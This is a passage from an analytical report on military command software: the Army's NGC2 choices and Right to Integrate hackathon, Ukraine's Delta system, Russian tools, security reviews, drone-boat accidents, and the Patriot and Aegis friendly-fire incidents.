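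| Role after June 2026 | Anduril still leads the division's full system | Lockheed Martin still leads the division's full system |

On 22 June, the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions. Anduril will combine Lattice with Palantir's Foundry and with software from Raft, a smaller company, to catalogue data and convert it between formats. The decision drew on ten months of feedback and data from the divisions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The announcement lists the exercises but gives no selection criteria, scores or comparison of the two systems on the same task.

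Even with scores, the comparison would be difficult. The 4th Division started with new equipment and trained over land in Colorado, while the 25th started with its existing network and had to connect sites across the Pacific. If messages took longer to arrive in the 25th, the cause could be Lockheed Martin's software, the older network or the several thousand kilometres between sites.

A fairer trial would test both systems on the same task, such as passing a target from a drone to an artillery unit during a ten-minute network outage. The Army could measure how long the target took to arrive, how many reports went missing and how often the drone and the artillery unit recorded different positions for it. It could then swap the systems between divisions and repeat the test. This would take a lot of training time, though probably less than equipping the whole Army with the weaker design.

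The Army also chose before its biggest test, Project Convergence, an exercise planned for July at the National Training Center. It had described the exercise as the culminating event, in which the 4th Division would use the system against an opposing force. Lockheed Martin still had three of its six planned Lightning Surge exercises to come. Anduril's 11-month prototype contract was due to end in June, which may have influenced the timing. Deciding early lets both divisions start working with the same data sooner, but it limits how much the remaining exercises can inform the choice.

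Lockheed Martin's work with the 25th Division could be a useful test of openness, because its team has to run the division's full system on a data layer led by Anduril, the company it was competing against. The boundary between the layers works as the Army intended if Lockheed Martin can add an application using only the published interfaces. If its engineers need private help from Anduril each time, the Army will have become dependent in a new way.

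Replacing the system will soon become expensive, because each division that learns it adds to the cost. The Army plans to equip 11 divisions within five years, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that it should take two or three years, Breaking Defense reported.

These exercises provide more evidence about sharing information than about directing uncrewed platforms. In March 2026, for example, soldiers in the 4th Division used Lattice to feed aerial surveillance into the command system, a much simpler task than coordinating a dozen vehicles in a search.

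There is even less evidence on allied use. Lightning Surge 3 took place during Balikatan, a regular exercise by American and Philippine forces. The Army's account describes connections between American sites but does not mention any data exchange with Philippine command systems. A useful allied trial would have each country bring the system it already owns, because borrowing American equipment for two weeks avoids most of the interoperability problem.

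### Operation Jailbreak

The Army has also tried to connect many existing systems at once. On 5 May 2026, it announced Right to Integrate, an initiative with ten companies, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and RTX. The companies agreed to open their interfaces at no cost to the Army, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint* (2026). Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called openness "industry's ticket to participate" and said this would apply especially to autonomous systems.

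The first event, Operation Jailbreak, brought engineers and soldiers together at Fort Carson, Colorado. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that it began on 7 May and would finish on 6 June. The U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026) calls it a three-week event, but that article appeared on 31 May, more than three weeks after 7 May, and describes the work as still going on. The planned end date was therefore more plausibly 6 June.

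The counts also vary slightly. The Army reports about 600 participants and MeriTalk more than 600, and both report more than 50 companies. The Army's article gives the number of "jailbroken" capabilities as more than 70 in one place and more than 74 in another, perhaps because the number rose during the event.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army pushes open-API architecture in Fort Carson hackathon* reports that engineers were "exposing and documenting APIs" for more than 70 capabilities in a live test environment. A system could thus be counted once other programs had a documented way to reach it. That is a necessary first step, but it doesn't mean that all 70 exchanged data with one another. Seventy systems form 2,415 possible pairs. Most of those pairs have no reason to connect, but a buyer would still learn much more from the number that passed useful data than from the number of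 open interfaces.

Some of the systems worked together. Engineers from competing companies tested connections on the Army's network in what the Army called validation zones. Driscoll said that interceptors the Army had never bought before could now use signals from existing radars to track incoming threats. This could be valuable for air defence because a new interceptor would not need its own radar. To judge such a link, the Army would have to measure how quickly the radar data reaches the interceptor and how accurate the data still is when it arrives.

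Miller also said that the cost of integrating commercial software with open interfaces had come close to zero. Jailbreak took a lot of labour, however. If 600 people had worked on all 30 days, the total would be 18,000 person-days, or more than 250 for each of 70 capabilities. The true figure must be lower, because participants had days off and some were soldiers or lawyers. Much of the work went into opening old interfaces for the first time, so later connections should take less work if the documentation is good.

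The companies documented their interfaces in an online API marketplace, which opened on 6 May. The Army planned to send the results to forces in the Middle East within 30 days. By 28 May, it had delivered only "a couple of patches", Miller told reporters. The updates were for command software that connects radars, cameras, drones and interceptors. Because of a relative pause in the fighting, nobody had yet used the updated systems offensively.

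The Army still planned rigorous testing of the newly opened capabilities at laboratories in Alabama and Maryland. The patches may have been tested separately before they left Fort Carson, but the wider set of connections was not ready for operational use.

The Army expects these connections to reduce the mental load on soldiers, who in many command posts had been gathering data by hand from eight or nine screens. Fewer screens should help, but an operator who sees a wrong label on the combined map can no longer check it against a separate screen.

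How long the connections last will depend on who maintains them. A company can update its radar software and break a connection that worked in May, even if the marketplace still holds the old documentation. The companies signed a statement of support, which is weaker than a contract with a deadline for repairs. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, said that future contracts would require documented APIs and modular designs, but systems the Army already owns may need new agreements. The Army could check whether the connections last by retesting all of them six months later, after the suppliers' routine updates, and publishing how many still worked without help from the engineers who had built them.

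## Command software in wartime use

Ukraine's command system, Delta, has been used far more heavily than any system in the American trials. It shows enemy positions, drone video and planned flights on a shared map, and Ukrainian forces have relied on it since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

### From a volunteers' map to an army-wide system

In 2014, a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka flew reconnaissance drones for Ukrainian troops fighting Russian-backed separatists. The drones' findings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, often after the target had gone, as co-founder Yaroslav Honchar recalls in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from front-line command posts. The group's solution was a digital map on which soldiers could mark targets. Members who had joined the army developed the first version in a military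 unit formed in 2016, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. Honchar says that NATO paid for the work, but that the Ukrainian army clung to paper maps and radios for years.

After the invasion began, Honchar used Delta in nearly encircled Kyiv to track Russian columns, partly from the reports of civilians who saw tanks pass their houses. In February 2023, the government approved the system and allowed it to run on servers abroad, as The Kyiv Independent's *Government introduces NATO standard Delta management defense system* reported. The defence ministry's innovation centre took over Delta from Aerorozvidka the same year, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, and the whole defence sector officially adopted it in August 2024. A year later, the defence minister ordered its use at every level of command, according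 to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*.

Troops still use other software alongside Delta. When the order came out, Janes reported that it was unclear when the forces would fully integrate Delta or whether it would become their main command system. Kropyva, a rival that first caught on with artillery units, was also popular. The two systems exchange data, but CSIS found that they were not fully integrated.

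By early 2025, the Delta map had become a family of applications. One schedules drone flights so that Ukrainian crews don't jam each other or compete for the same frequencies. Others identify friendly drones, carry live video and messages, or search the video for enemy vehicles. Delta's lead developer counted more than 30 releases in 2022, while the US Navy planned new Aegis software every four years. The comparison is unfair to Aegis, which directs missiles and needs much more testing than a map.

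### From a sighting to a strike

James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes the process in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator watches about 30 live feeds chosen from a larger pool. Software called Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one of them. A person reviews the image, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, and publishes it to the map with the time, the coordinates and the reporting user's name. Nearby units see it immediately, and anyone with doubts can message the source. A local commander who already has authority to attack can strike a vehicle in their area without waiting for a distant headquarters.

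Méheut and Konovalova watched a duty officer respond when a Russian soldier ran along a tree line. The officer logged the coordinates, a marker appeared on the map, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

Delta's records should make it easier to reconstruct an attack. The system never deletes data, according to CSIS, and an officer can open the record of a Russian howitzer to see when someone first spotted it and which units have attacked it. By contrast, Lattice's shared map provided no history, according to the older edition of Anduril's documentation.

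Mistaken labels spread on Delta's map as they do on Lattice's, so human review is very important. The ministry reports that Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect each one. The 70 per cent figure accounts for missed vehicles but not false alarms, so a reviewer would also want to know how often Avengers flags a civilian car or a Ukrainian truck as an enemy vehicle.

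### Four hundred drone types on one map

Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. Writing and maintaining an adaptor for each type would be a huge job. Delta avoids much of this work because it can get much of its information from people. According to NextGenDefense, crews enter the route, the task and the drone's details into Mission Control, the scheduling application. Manual entry takes the place of an adaptor and works for almost any drone, but it takes soldiers' time, and a typing error can put a flight in the wrong place.

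Some drones have a more direct connection through UA DroneID, a protocol for telling friendly drones from enemy ones. The Odessa Journal reported that more than 15 manufacturers had adopted it and that dozens more were joining. Its developers kept the requirements minimal so that manufacturers could comply quickly. One manufacturer can produce several types, so they may account for many more than 15 of the 400 types, but probably not for most of them.

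US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta integrates "every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform", but that is true at most of the shared picture. Showing a drone's position or video is much easier than sending it commands. In NATO's terms, an officer who watches another unit's video through Delta has level 1 access, the lowest, and cannot point the camera or steer the aircraft. In the strikes described above, Delta supplied a location, and pilots still had to fly the drones there.

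At REPMUS 2024, a naval exercise in Portugal, the Ukrainian navy used Delta to coordinate more than fifty uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. According to Frag Out! Magazine, one of the two teams at the 2025 exercise used Delta as its command system and operated air and sea drones from Ukraine and several NATO countries. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Delta was used to send orders directly to the vehicles or to assign tasks to their crews.

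The difference would matter in the search for the minelayer. A map like Delta's could show the frigate all twelve platforms fairly soon, even if some crews had to type in the platforms' positions. But the officer would still need Maker B's software, or a crew running it, to turn one of Maker B's boats.

### A common platform that the state controls

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews in Ukraine, presents the country's combat software as evidence for open, adaptable architectures. This fairly describes how units combine tools. Vezha, the application that organises live video, began in a territorial defence battalion before the ministry's centre improved it and brought it into Delta. Delta itself is only partly open.

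Delta is most open in its data formats. Its tools follow NATO standards, a NATO spokesperson told Janes, and in 2023 it proved compatible with 15 command and awareness systems from 10 countries. That year it was also able to exchange data over Link 16, the NATO data link for fighters and air defences. In July 2024 it was connected to TOPAZ, the Polish artillery control system.

Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Patriots, F-16s, Mirages to connect to NATO's* reported that, after the successful test, Ukraine still had to sign a licence for routine use of the NATO software that controls F-16 and Mirage fighters and Patriot air defences through Link 16. It had signed by the beginning of June 2025, when Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine F-16 pilots get NATO-level battlefield vision through Link-16 military Wi-Fi protocol* appeared.

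CSIS argues that Ukraine got a cleaner design by starting with modern drones and sensors and connecting older systems later. The dates of the Link 16 and TOPAZ connections fit that account. But Delta's developers were already testing a NATO standard in 2019, so they had considered compatibility with the alliance's systems before adding these links.

Delta's source code is still closed to most outsiders, though this may change. In *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system* (Allison, 2026), Serhii Zahriichuk, the chief technology officer of the ministry's centre, says the centre wants to open Delta to Ukrainian companies by the end of 2026, test it for some months, including for security, and then share the code with partner countries. Partners would receive updates and could add features. This would resemble an open-source community, but only approved governments and companies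 could join. Zahriichuk expects the first foreign users to test Delta, not to depend on it in operations.

Germany is due to be the first country to get access to Ukraine's Delta. In November 2026 it signed a letter of intent to use, adapt and help develop the software without access to Ukraine's combat data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*, 2026). The two countries left the technical and legal terms to a later agreement. The most important term for Germany may be whether it can keep running and changing its copy if Ukraine stops sending updates.

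Ukraine's defence ministry still controls changes to Delta. Drone makers connect to UA DroneID through government bodies, and the ministry sets the requirements. Delo.ua's *Українські розробники отримали доступ до платформи Avengers Labs для навчання ШІ-дронів* reported that the ministry has also given Ukrainian defence companies access to its platform for training AI models. The US Navy's strict test would require a process in which those companies vote on or formally negotiate Delta's interfaces, but public accounts describe no such process. Delta is therefore better described as a government-controlled common platform than as an open architecture.

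Ukraine's state ownership of its command software is close to the public ownership that Bondar and Mande recommend for the United States, except that they want private firms to write the software. Ukraine's example also partly answers Terhorst's doubt that governments have enough engineers. But Ukraine found its engineers largely among volunteers during a fight for national survival, and even so, CSIS reports that state ownership makes hiring harder. A navy in peacetime should not expect the same supply of engineers.

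### Several people for each drone

Even with this software, drones still need people to operate them. A typical strike by one first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers by watching its camera feed, takes three to six people. A larger attack that also uses reconnaissance and bomber drones needs a pilot for each drone.

Ukrainian forces entered more than 200,000 drone hits into Delta in June 2026, or over 6,600 a day, according to *Fighting system DELTA*, a news list from the Ukrainian site Censor.net. If a crew of four averaged two hits a day, that total would require 3,300 crews, or 13,200 people, not counting those who were resting or whose drones had missed. Ukraine can strike at this scale mainly because it has many crews. Delta helps them find targets and avoid interfering with each other.

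Most of the autonomy in use is narrow. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI mainly helped with navigation and with recognising and tracking targets, while people kept control of lethal decisions. They consider small teams of people and machines more practical for now than autonomous swarms. Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the last part of an attack by hand because they hit more often that way. Automatic tracking is most useful when jamming starts to break the link.

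The Russian V2U drone is the most likely exception. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) reports that the drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to use painted markings to fly in groups. The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but it is much weaker evidence of how the software picks a target or how often it picks the wrong one. Bondar also reports that the drones have caused civilian casualties.

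CSIS has described drone autonomy inconsistently. Bondar and Mande's later paper states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Either way, command software cannot communicate with a drone that has no radio link once it has taken off, so no commander can view its sensor feed or call it back.

### Russia's move to smaller tools

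Unlike Ukraine, Russia began with a comprehensive system. From the early 2000s, its defence ministry worked towards a single automated network linking every sensor, commander and weapon. The ministry wrote standards for terminology, architecture and data, and in 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system built on open-source code, as the common base. The tactical part of the network was in production by 2018. In the field it suffered from unreliable data links, uneven integration and weak resistance to jamming, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

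Russian front-line units turned to civilian products instead. They planned routes and marked targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and shared drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted the army's coordination. In early 2025, a doctored copy of AlpineQuest began leaking its users' locations and files.

Glaz/Groza, which anonymous developers created in about 2023, does a narrower job than Delta. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target in the Glaz app, which works out the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet running Groza. Groza calculates how to aim the gun or mortar, and an officer passes the figures to the crew. When the first round lands, the drone operator marks the impact and Groza calculates a correction. CSIS reports that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours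 to a few minutes. By August 2025, the software was in relatively widespread use. Newer versions also let units plan drone routes and reserve frequencies, the same tasks that Ukraine built Mission Control to handle.

Svod is the Russian defence ministry's own attempt to provide a shared tactical picture. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced it in August 2025, with field trials due that autumn. In January 2026, Russia was still preparing to deploy it, according to a Forbes analysis cited by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media in *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”*. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was a new design or a reworking of earlier projects. The ministry is also planning a unified system for managing drone missions. Russia is still pursuing central control, though it has postponed the network that was supposed to connect everything.

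Russia's experience shows that standards do not produce a working system by themselves. After two decades of standards, and with a common operating system, its soldiers ended up using Discord. CSIS mostly blames the institutions. State research institutes were accustomed to building missiles and jammers, and they still gathered software requirements through paper questionnaires. Standards may well have helped a more capable developer, as NATO's helped Ukraine connect Delta to allied systems.

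### Dependence on Starlink

Ukraine owns its command software, Delta, which stores and processes data on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Soldiers at the front therefore need an internet connection to use it, and many rely on Starlink, a satellite service owned by the American company SpaceX.

Two interruptions to Starlink service illustrate the risk. Reuters reported in July 2025 that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered a cut in coverage over parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Its sources said that surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. On 24 July 2025, a software failure at SpaceX took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that the service had failed along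 the entire front and that crews had flown combat missions without video feeds.

Russia has used Starlink too. In February 2026, Ukraine restricted Russian use of it on long-range drones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). SpaceX runs the network, so Ukraine could hardly have done this without the company's help. The restriction helped Ukraine, but it also showed how much power a supplier can have over a battlefield without owning any of the command software.

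Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian forces have adapted by combining several satellite and ground links and by processing more data near the front. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas, told CEPA's *The Heart of War* that Delta can work offline. Soldiers can presumably still consult a saved map, but they could not receive new sightings or live video until the connection returned. Andreasen urges the US Army to practise with interrupted cloud access and to keep local copies of the operational picture. Both measures would be sensible for the frigate as well.

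### American software over Iran

The United States used AI-assisted command software, including Maven, on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that AI tools were helping staff sift large amounts of data in seconds. He added that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

This puts a human in the loop, at least as a matter of policy, but it reveals little about the quality of the decisions. An officer who approves 60 targets in an hour has one minute for each. Cooper's statement didn't include how long each review took, what evidence the officer saw, or how many of the software's suggestions people rejected, and an outsider would need all three to judge the officer's role.

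### What wartime evidence can show

War is a severe test of whether people can use a system. Frag Out! Magazine describes an army made up largely of mobilised civilians with an average age of about 40, many with little experience of digital systems. Delta has spread through that army despite jamming, cyberattacks and heavy losses, and no exercise at Fort Carson could provide comparable evidence that people can use a system.

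It is hard to tell how much of Ukraine's success is due to Delta. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time between reporting an enemy position and firing the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. But during the war, Ukraine also acquired Starlink and far more drones, and gave local commanders more authority. The front line became fairly static, so crews could memorize it, and money and engineers arrived because the need was desperate. Any of these changes could have shortened the delay, and a closed system with the same support might have done so too.

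Exercises with Ukrainian troops also make it hard to separate the effect of the software from the experience of its users. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia, where the drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day, according to CEPA. The specialists also had years of combat experience. The organisers could have begun to separate the two effects if half of the Ukrainian teams had used an ordinary NATO system instead.

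Official figures need similar care. In August 2025, the ministry credited Delta with supporting attacks on more than 2,000 targets a day, less than a third of the daily hits recorded in June 2026. Strikes may have increased, but more units may also have started recording their hits. The figures may also measure different things, since one target, such as a howitzer, can be hit several times. The ministry requires video for at least some claims. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, checks recordings of every hit on a Russian drone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026). This makes the count more reliable than an unsupported tally, although one part of the government is checking another.

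Secrecy hides many failures. Ukraine has good reason not to publish Delta's outages, mistaken identifications or security breaches while Russia could exploit them. Reporters see only the command posts that the army lets them visit. For information on Russia, CSIS relied on official journals, state media and more than 150 Telegram channels, where developers are more likely to advertise successes than analyze failures.

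Survivorship adds to the bias. Delta is famous because it outlasted other tools that volunteers built, and those that failed are hard to study. Failed flights are also hard to study, since a drone lost to jamming on its way to the target produces no video of a hit. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* reported that Mission Control had recorded more than 3 million strike missions by October 2026. The ministry may therefore already have the data to correct for this bias. It could match missions to hits, then compare brigades that adopted Delta early with similar brigades that adopted it later on the same part of the front, though it might have to wait until the war is over to publish the results.

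## Security reviews and accident investigations

Armies at war rarely publish their software failures, but peacetime reviews sometimes become public. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army official responsible for authorising the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), signed an internal memo that rated the system a "very high risk". The Army had announced Anduril's contract for the prototype seven weeks earlier.

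### The Army's memo

"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify the software's security either. The Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, published by BNN Bloomberg, details each complaint.

Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties. In the search for the minelayer, a technician who maintains Maker B's boats could have read the strike plans for Maker D's armed aircraft. If users could change data as freely as they could read it, the technician could also have relabelled a fishing boat as hostile, and the commander could not have relied on the display.

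The prototype also kept no log of what users did, so nobody could detect misuse as it happened or reconstruct it afterwards. The names in Lattice's task records would not replace such a log, because they don't identify people who only read or copy data.

The third complaint was about other companies' applications, some of which the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Code scanners raise false alarms and many real flaws are out of an attacker's reach, so these counts don't show how many ways an attacker had in. But until someone had reviewed the findings, the Army could not anticipate how the software would behave under attack.

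The flaws were more dangerous together than separately, because an intruder who got in through an unchecked application would have met few limits inside and left little record. Chiulli warned of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access".

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company later said it had corrected the flaws within weeks and that reviewers had found them in a testing environment. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of sorting and mitigating weaknesses.

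None of these replies disputes what Chiulli found in early September. Palantir's reply and all of Chiulli's criticisms could be true, because a sound platform can still host flawed applications, and the people who set it up can leave out access limits.

Haste is the best-supported explanation for the prototype's security deficiencies. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli on "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. Anduril had boasted of a working prototype in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. Third-party applications account for the vulnerabilities the Army counted, but not for the missing log and access limits, which the shared platform is supposed to provide.

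Proprietary design is a weaker explanation for the problems with NGC2. The Army required an open architecture for it, according to The Washington Times (2025), and open and proprietary systems alike can have good logs or none. Buying from a traditional contractor wouldn't have guaranteed better security. Fortune (2016) reported that Pentagon testers also found weaknesses in WIN-T, an earlier Army network from General Dynamics, and warned that these put the whole defence network at risk because so many systems connected to WIN-T.

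### What had changed by August 2026

NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors when the Army showed it to reporters in the Mojave Desert. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers can use it. The Army has shut out vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command has spent a year assessing the system's defences alongside the other tests.

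During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is good evidence that the Army can now see and stop some of what Chiulli feared, but it comes from officers who are testing the system. Repeating Chiulli's review with the same counts would provide stronger evidence.

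If the monitor on the frigate wrongly flagged a busy tracking application as compromised, quarantining the application could deprive the officers of their combined picture of the minelayer during the search. They would need an immediate warning and a backup. Some soldiers at the exercise kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets.

Access controls can also fail because they are too awkward to use. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. With the old login, officers might well have left one account open for a whole watch, and everyone's actions would then have been logged under one person's name.

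### Three failed tests with drone boats

Between May and July 2025, three US Navy tests of uncrewed boats went wrong. In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software when some of them rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the Navy. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report that Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces in part. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen.

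The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said it had fixed a software fault before testing resumed, and that large integration events are the right place for such faults to appear.

On 23 June, a boat with autonomy software from L3Harris, an American defence contractor, capsized the vessel that was towing it out of a Californian harbour. An extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, posted on the blog Isegoria as *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes the accident. The boat's engine should have been in neutral and its autonomy mode off. When that mode came on, the software tried to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, which is sensible at sea but dangerous under tow. The boat sped up, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and overturned it.

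The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone and ended up in the water. The drone then turned back towards the captain. A second towboat moved between them, and a third pulled the captain out, unhurt. This took three minutes, too little time to find the right operator and explain the problem over a radio.

Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company. Disabling the lock should not start the boat by itself, so something else probably went wrong too. The Navy's early statement, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, referred to an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the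 command.

In July, a boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that one boat was made by Saronic and the other by its rival BlackSea. Both companies and the Navy declined to comment.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both resulted from software failures combined with human error. The failures included a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two other people. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

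If Reuters' source is right, some of the trouble arose at the boundary between vehicle control and mission autonomy, which A-GRA and UMAA standardise. A published interface would have let both sides test the connection in advance, but the tests would have revealed the fault only if they had included a boat under tow. A single supplier might have found the fault more easily, but its operator could still have sent the wrong command.

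In the May accident, operators could find the boats but not direct them. In the June accident, the person in most danger could not stop the boat and probably could not tell which mode it was in. The Navy's test team later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons.

The accidents also show that no single fallback is safe everywhere. Idling would have prevented the June accident, but it created a hazard in May and left a boat in another's path in July. If one of Maker B's boats stalls during the search, the orchestration layer should mark it as an obstacle and send the others around it.

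### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, a US Army air defence system, combines radar, control software and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British inquiry that listed eight groups of contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have.

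Other checks failed too. The battery sent the aircraft an encrypted electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment was faulty and did not reply. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture.

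The crew had about a minute to decide. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training included little about false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. There was a human in the loop, but the crew had to catch the system's mistake using information that came almost entirely from the system itself.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second check before any launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains what happened next. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the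 batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had followed their training. The commanders had added a human check, but it depended on everyone remembering what "ready" meant in each mode. A frigate's crew could repeat the mistake if "prepare" only moved Maker D's aircraft into position in one mode but also authorised it to attack in another.

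Patriot's automation worked well against ballistic missiles, the threat it was meant for. The system engaged all nine that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

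Hawley traces the mismatch to reused software. One of the contractor's engineers said that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Far fewer ambiguous objects fly there than in Patriot's airspace. Open architectures encourage this kind of reuse. A module reused on a new platform still relies on the assumptions made for the old one, and an interface test won't reveal that they no longer hold.

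Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. After 2003, the Army added more supervision of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but did not lengthen training much. Similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The automation-bias research described earlier supports that concern.

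After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of combat.

### Aegis and the *Gettysburg*

Aegis is a useful comparison with Patriot because it also combines radars, automation and missiles, but with a large ship's crew around it. In remarks the U.S. Army published, Paul Scharre contrasted the two systems with weapons that operate with nobody present. He said that both Patriot and Aegis have had accidents, but that people can directly and immediately reassert control over either. His remarks do not show that Aegis crews supervise automation better than Patriot crews do.

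A recent accident is a reason not to assume so. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The crew's information had been unreliable for weeks. The Link 16 data link had regular outages and was down for about three hours that evening. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also had faults. Air Force Times (2025) reports that the crew wrongly believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared as "unknown" contacts, and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

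Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire. The order would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it still mattered because the crew had other friendly aircraft on its screens.

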